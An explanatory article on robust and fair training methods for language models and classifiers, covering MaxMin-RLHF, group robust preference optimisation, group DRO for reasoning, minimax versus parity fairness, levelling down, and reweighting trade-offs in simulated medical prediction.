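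Preference training usually fits one reward model, which scores answers, to everybody's comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers the first of two answers with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If 80% of raters always prefer a detailed answer and 20% always prefer a short one, the best fit puts the detailed answer ahead by ln 4, or about 1.4. The language model then learns to give everyone detailed answers.

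Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They then train a single language model to maximise

min over g of (average reward for group g) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β controls how far the model may move. The method needs no group labels, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same rater, and somebody has to choose the number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats.

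In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters, following instructions about what to prefer. When two groups of raters were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The table shows how often the trained model won when judged by the preferences of whichever group the model served less well.

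| Pair of groups | One reward model, raters 10:1 | One reward model, raters 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Second | 46.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from an even mix of raters, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and the gains over it are only 1 to 6 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. All three pairs showed a gain, which is mildly encouraging.

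The objective itself also has a problem. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its predicted preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward. Someone therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups, much as a classifier's developers have to choose calibration constants.

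Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For each comparison, h is the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same change for the rejected one. The DPO loss is

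log(1 + e^(−βh)),

so it falls as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. Group robust preference optimisation minimises the largest average loss of any group, using the familiar exponential update for the group weights. It also states the rater's group in the prompt. The model can therefore learn different answers for different groups, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to find a compromise.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 items per country. They treated the most popular answer in a country as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using a squared loss to limit overconfidence. Averaged over five runs, the robust method had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-off country than ordinary preference training, and it narrowed the gap between countries.

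The two countries that received extra weight, apparently Egypt and Japan, were already doing worst before this stage. Both had more data than India or China, so giving smaller groups more weight would have favoured the wrong countries. In simulations, group DRO's lead over size-based weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

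This test at least used real people's opinions. But accuracy here means ranking a country's most popular answer above another one. If 55% of a country chose that answer, the training data record it as the country's preference and omit the views of the other 45%. A model that gives everyone from the country the majority's view could be accurate by this measure and still serve many of them badly.

### Three kinds of change in preferences

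In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) extended the uncertainty set to three levels. The worst case can include a different mix of groups, altered prompts within a group, and reversals of some of the raters' choices. To guard against these changes, the method reweights the groups, makes small changes to the internal representations of prompts, and penalises excessive confidence in the recorded choices.

The last of these addresses a weakness of ordinary DRO, which can treat noisy examples as hard ones. If a fraction ρ of the choices might be wrong, the loss is lowest when the model's margin in favor of the recorded answer is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.1, this margin is about 2.2, or 90% confidence. Ordinary DPO has no such limit, so its loss keeps falling as confidence grows.

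Jian and Yang's results suggest that reweighting the groups contributed little. When they changed the mix of groups, worst-group accuracy on a half-billion-parameter model was 76.2% with ordinary DPO, 76.8% with group reweighting alone, and 81.7% with the full method. On a one-billion-parameter model, group reweighting alone left accuracy unchanged at 83.4%. The groups were six clusters of text from a dataset about emotions, and reward functions supplied the preferences, so even the full method's gain doesn't show how it would treat different populations.

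### Weighting problems by difficulty

Group relative policy optimisation, a popular method for training models to reason, shares the abbreviation GRPO with group robust preference optimisation. Its "group" is several answers to the same prompt, and it does not optimise for the worst-performing group of people or problems. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and one of four answers is right, the right one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

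Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, added group DRO to this method in January 2026. Their reweighting works as follows:

1. For each problem, estimate how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, using recent results.
2. Sort the problems into ten bins by this success rate. A problem changes bins only when its rate clearly crosses a boundary.
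3. Keep a running average of the loss in each bin.
4. Give bins with higher average losses exponentially larger weights, up to a cap, and multiply the advantages by these weights.

The adversary that sets these weights uses each bin's average loss because a total would favour common bins. A bin with 200 problems and a loss of 0.2 each has a total of 40, while one with 10 problems and a loss of 1 each has a total of 10. Using the average gives the second bin more weight. An optional adjustment for each bin's share of the batch further increases the weight of rare bins.

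A separate method varies the number of attempts per problem across bins, keeping the average at four, and does not change these weights. In theory, the number of attempts per problem should be proportional to the square root of the bin's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved in at least one of eight attempts.

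| Model size | Ordinary training | Reweighted problems | Redistributed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points. The headline figure of 13.13% is the relative increase from 56.3% to 63.7%. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are all somewhat higher than they would be with a stopping point fixed in advance. The gains are also averages over benchmarks. Only a small additional study measures worst-group accuracy. It uses MATH, a set of competition problems, and the share of problems in the worst group that the model solved on a single attempt rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

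The method probably doesn't concentrate on the problems where the model does worst. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero, so giving the problem a large weight has no effect. The loss also doesn't measure how often the model fails. The advantages for a problem average zero, so the loss just before an update is close to zero whether one attempt in ten succeeds or nine in ten. In the experiments, the early weights favoured partly solved problems over the many unsolved ones, and about 45% of the problems were still in the lowest bin for the smallest model at the end of training. The gains are better evidence for training on problems the model can sometimes solve than for protecting its worst group.

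### What carries over from classifiers?

The choice of baseline matters as much for language models as for classifiers, and the smallest group isn't always the one that needs help. Overfitting should be less of a problem in pretraining, because a model typically sees most of its text only a few times and can't fit all of it. It remains a risk in preference training. The five countries in Ramesh and colleagues' study supplied about 2,500 items in total, very little for a model with 2 billion parameters.

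Unsolvable problems are less dangerous in reinforcement learning than mislabelled examples are in classification. A classifier's loss on a mislabelled example stays high and can attract more and more weight, while a problem that the model never solves produces no advantage for the weight to multiply. Unreliable rewards are a greater concern. If the answer key is wrong and the model occasionally gives the same wrong answer, training rewards the mistake, and a high weight on that bin reinforces it further. Panaganti and colleagues list errors in the rewards and in the difficulty estimates as open problems.

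Disagreement between populations is harder to handle because more data won't remove it. In a classification task such as detecting pneumonia, better data can bring the model closer to the one correct answer for each patient. But two groups of raters may want different answers to the same prompt, and a model that answers everyone the same way can't satisfy both. Telling the model which group a user belongs to lets it answer each group differently, but this requires knowing the user's group and risks treating people as typical members of it.

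The most important missing evidence is from the people these methods are supposed to help. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated raters in their main tests, Ramesh and colleagues measured how models ranked survey answers, and Jian and Yang used clusters of text. None of these studies asked members of different populations to judge the finished model's answers or compared speakers of different dialects. Hashimoto and colleagues' 2018 autocomplete experiment came closer because people tried and rated the systems, but those systems were far simpler than a modern language model.

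## Does a lower worst-group error make a model fairer?

A lower worst-group error makes a model fairer by the minimax standard, which judges a model only by the error of its worst-off group. Parity standards instead require equal rates across groups. Both approaches require choosing which errors to count and for which groups. These choices matter in practice. In a 2026 simulation, reweighting lowered the highest miss rate of any group and narrowed the gap between groups, but it also made the model miss more cases in a minority group.

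### The case for minimax fairness

Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource that a model distributes among groups, so they draw on Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls also argued that such an arrangement is stable because minorities have reason to accept it. Training for average accuracy is closer to utilitarianism, which considers total welfare and ignores how it is distributed.

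Objections to Rawls's principle also apply here, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge. Altham criticised its focus on an abstract worst-off group instead of demographic groups or individuals, and Mueller and colleagues criticised its extreme aversion to risk. Harsanyi proposed instead a utilitarianism with diminishing returns, in which a gain counts for less the better off somebody already is. Suppose one model has error rates of 30% and 10% for two equally large groups, and another has 29% and 28%. The second model is better by the minimax standard, although it lowers one group's error rate by only one point and raises the other's by 18. The first model is better if we add up the squares of the error rates, which is one way to give high errors extra weight, because its total is 0.10 and the second model's is 0.16.

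An advantage of minimax fairness over parity is that it doesn't reward making a better-off group worse off. It doesn't forbid this either, since error rates of 20% and 10% have the same maximum as 20% and 20%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) therefore limits the choice to Pareto-efficient models, those for which no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for one. Among these, it selects the model with the lowest worst-group risk.

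They also proved that a model with equal risks across groups can't be better than the minimax model for any group. If the equal-risk model gives every group a risk of c, its worst-group risk is c. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group risk, so none of its groups has a risk above c. A policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and raise the lower risks to match the highest, but this doesn't directly help anyone.

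Martinez and colleagues find the model by training on weighted groups, shifting weight towards the groups whose expected loss is still too high, and retraining. They tested this method by predicting from intensive-care notes which patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap |
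|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The gain over ERM is very large, but much of it probably comes from predicting death more often, since ERM did poorly on patients who died. The last row is more relevant to the dispute with parity. The adjustment narrowed the gap by almost six points, but it lowered average accuracy by nearly four points and did not improve results for the worst group.

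*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the minimax requirement by minimising overall error while keeping each group's error at or below a cap, γ. In each training round, a group's weight rises if its error is above the cap and falls back towards its share of the population if its error is below. In the original θ example, with 90% of people in group A, a cap of 0.36 gives θ = 0.4 and an average loss of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the strict minimax solution and 0.09 for ERM.

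If the aim is to limit one type of error, training needs a cap on the worst group's rate of that error. Strict minimax training has a trivial solution, because a model can avoid all false positives by never predicting a positive. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the model with the lowest overall error had a false-positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% raised the overall error to 39%, and capping it at zero raised it to 44%.

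Diana and colleagues also compared minimax training with an algorithm that equalises error rates. On the COMPAS training data, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while the other algorithm gave every group an error of 38% to 39%. Parity did not require errors that high, because raising every group's error to 32.5% would also have achieved it.

### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that methods for enforcing parity often level down. They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer with lower recall (the share of true cases it finds) for Black patients than for white patients.

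Suppose recall is 60% for Black patients and 80% for white patients, with 1,000 future cases in each group. A method that equalises recall with the least loss of accuracy changes the least certain predictions in both groups. If recall becomes 70% in both groups, the system finds 100 more cases among Black patients and misses 100 more among white patients. It could find the extra cases among Black patients without missing more among white patients, because the two sets of decisions concern different people.

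Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Both reached parity by raising a rate for the disadvantaged group and lowering it for the advantaged one. These results alone don't prove that the advantaged group's losses were avoidable, so they also set separate decision thresholds for men and women on the Adult income data. Women's rate of positive predictions could rise to the men's level without changing the men's rate, though this reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary parity did.

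The results were worse in computer vision. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that most fairness methods in this field narrowed the recall gap between groups by lowering average recall for every group. None of the published approaches they examined had measured error rates on held-out data, even though large networks make almost no errors on their training data.

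Robust training can also aim for parity. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, apply group DRO separately to each class and allow negative weights. For two groups, the weights are (1 + √ρ)/2 for the group with the higher loss and (1 − √ρ)/2 for the other, where ρ sets the strength of the penalty on the gap between their losses. With ρ = 1, the weights are 1 and 0, as in ordinary group DRO. With ρ = 4, they are 1.5 and −0.5, so raising the better-off group's loss can reduce the weighted loss that training minimizes. For example, group losses of 0.3 and 0.2 give a weighted loss of 0.35, while losses of 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.30. Jung and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy and parity than most competing methods on tabular, image and text data, but a good trade-off can still include levelling down.

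Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates. Every group must have at least a certain recall, precision or selection rate, and a developer may reduce one group's rate only if another group's improvement requires it. This resembles the error cap of Diana and colleagues. However, the threshold adjustments that Mittelstadt and colleagues use require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Diana and colleagues note that using protected traits for prediction is illegal in some areas, such as credit and insurance.

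### What can defenders of parity reply?

Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so they think levelling down improves an outcome in at least one respect. But most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can object to missed cancers without giving up on equality.

A stronger reply is that some goods are scarce. If colleges have long given men's sports far more money than women's, they may not be able to afford to fund every team at the level of the richest, and a fair division then requires taking some money from the richest teams. The same applies to jobs and university places, but much less to diagnosis, where finding one patient's cancer doesn't normally reduce another patient's chance of an accurate result.

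Levelling down can also pressure people with the power to improve matters. When a lawsuit tried to block same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the law. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly withhold good performance from the most profitable group until a model works acceptably for everyone. Słowik and Bottou's voice assistant example suggests a risk that companies would drop the product instead of improving it.

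The motive for levelling down also matters. In 1971, the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The closure denied pools to Black and white residents equally, but it expressed contempt for Black residents and gave them nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, but they find that developers rarely justify it and often don't notice they are doing it. Even where levelling down is unjustified, a lack of parity can still be a sign that a model may be failing someone.

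### Who counts as worst off?

One problem with minimax fairness is that a group whose outcomes are hard to predict can determine the model for everyone, because group DRO can put all the weight on it, as earlier examples showed. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares three ways of choosing among efficient models. Group DRO minimises the highest risk, minimax regret minimises the largest gap between a group's risk and its best achievable risk, and the paper's own criterion maximises the smallest relative improvement. Relative improvement is the share of the possible improvement that a group receives. The table illustrates the three criteria with invented numbers. Both groups start from a risk of 0.50, and the best achievable risk is 0.40 for the hard group and 0.10 for the easy one.

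| Model | Risk of hard group | Risk of easy group | Highest risk | Largest regret | Smallest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.40 | **0.41** | 0.30 | 25% |
| Second | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.10 | **70%** |
| Third | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.46 | **0.06** | 40% |

Each criterion selects a different model (in bold). Compared with the second model, group DRO's choice lowers the hard group's risk by 0.02 but doubles the easy group's risk. The other two criteria avoid this trade-off, but they require estimates of the lowest achievable risks, and relative improvement also depends on the starting point.

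The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of criterion, and the group with the highest error isn't always the disadvantaged one. In the Adult data, Martinez and colleagues found that an ordinary model was 92.3% accurate for women and 80.5% accurate for men, so minimax training by sex prioritizes men. Yet Mittelstadt and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier predicted a high income much less often for women. A lender that used such predictions to approve loans could turn women down more often than men.

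Groups with equal error rates can also differ in the kinds of error they face. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, 100 of them ill. In one group, a model misses 90 ill people and raises 10 false alarms. In the other, it misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but most of the ill people in the first go untreated. Which kind of error is worse depends on how the model is used. A missed case of rabies is far worse than an unnecessary treatment, while a false prediction that somebody will reoffend can keep them in prison.

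Without group labels, it is also unclear whom the training protects. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of a majority of 900 and 20% of a minority of 100, and its mistakes have the highest losses. It makes 90 mistakes in the majority and 20 in the minority, so about 82% of the tenth of examples with the highest losses will typically come from the majority, although the minority's error rate is twice as high. Because of this mismatch, Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their own method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. They add that fairness is fundamentally a causal question, which a method based only on losses can only partly address.

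### A smaller gap with more missed cases

Ionescu and colleagues examined who is made worse off when reweighting narrows a gap between groups. They generated datasets of 10,000 artificial people, each with three random characteristics, a group and an outcome such as an illness. The illness affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which made up either a fifth or half of the population. All labels were correct. They trained models on 70% of the people, with and without weights that make group and outcome independent, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 3,000 times.

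When the illness was equally common in both groups, the weights made almost no difference. The most troubling case was the one in which a 20% minority had the higher rate of illness. With logistic regression, the gap between the groups' miss rates (the share of ill people whom the model fails to flag) fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. But the minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This 6.1-point rise accounts for 74% of the narrowing, and the majority's improvement of about two points accounts for the rest.

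The weights have this effect because they make the illness look equally common in both groups, at the overall rate of 10.7%. That rate is closer to the majority's 10% than to the minority's 13.5% because the majority is larger. The model therefore raises its risk estimates slightly for the majority and lowers them much more for the minority. Someone in the minority with a true risk of 55% gets an estimate of about 48%, below the 50% needed for a positive prediction.

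| Group with the higher rate of illness | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| Half of the population | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

In the last row, the minority had the lower rate, and its miss rate fell by 11.2 points. Many people would accept that exchange. When the minority had the higher rate, its miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points under all six types of model in the study. With a decision tree, reweighting turned a gap of 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

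Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case. For logistic regression and the minority with the higher rate, the study's averages imply roughly these numbers per 10,000 members of each group.

| Group | Missed cases | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, before | 414 | 327 | 7.4% |
| Minority, after | 497 | 256 | 7.5% |
| Majority, before | 410 | 262 | 6.7% |
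| Majority, after | 389 | 284 | 6.7% |

In the minority, missed cases rose and false alarms fell by almost as many, because the predictions that changed were close calls. Even the minority's error rate barely moved, so measuring worst-group error would not have revealed the change. Across the whole population, the extra missed cases in the minority are almost cancelled out by the missed cases avoided in the much larger majority.

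The majority gained, so this is not levelling down in the strict sense. The reweighted model would even be preferable under a minimax standard based on miss rates, because the highest miss rate fell from about 41% to 39%. But the minority's loss was probably unnecessary, because lowering the decision threshold for the majority alone would also have found more of the majority's cases, though with more false alarms. Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds as an alternative but didn't test them.

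The conclusion is the opposite if the records miss many of the minority's cases. This may happen with postpartum depression, for which doctors are less likely to screen or treat women from ethnic minorities. Suppose that the true rate is still 13.5% but doctors record only half of the cases. The minority's recorded rate is then 6.75%, and the weights raise it to the overall recorded rate of about 9.4%. Risk estimates for the minority therefore move closer to the true risk. The test data would misrepresent this improvement, because some of the newly flagged women would be ill but counted as false alarms.

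The size of these effects in real data is uncertain. The simulated characteristics were unrelated to group membership, the models received the group as an input, and the threshold was always 50%, which is high for an illness that affects about a tenth of people.

### Reports that make such shifts visible

Fairness reports often give only the difference between two groups' rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to tell who gained and who lost. A report on reweighting should give each group's missed cases and false alarms separately, before and after the change, along with the number of people and true cases in the group. It needs both types of error because one can improve while the other gets worse. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, giving models information about group membership improved their predictions overall, but a higher detection rate often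 came with a higher false alarm rate, or the reverse.

Each figure also needs a margin of error. One test set in the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues contained only about 81 ill members of the minority, so a miss rate of 30.7% has a margin of about ten points either way. The rise of 6.1 points amounts to five patients. Developers can detect such a small change more reliably by running both models on the same patients and counting how many change from found to missed and how many from missed to found. They should also state how patients came to be tested, because these counts omit unrecorded cases.
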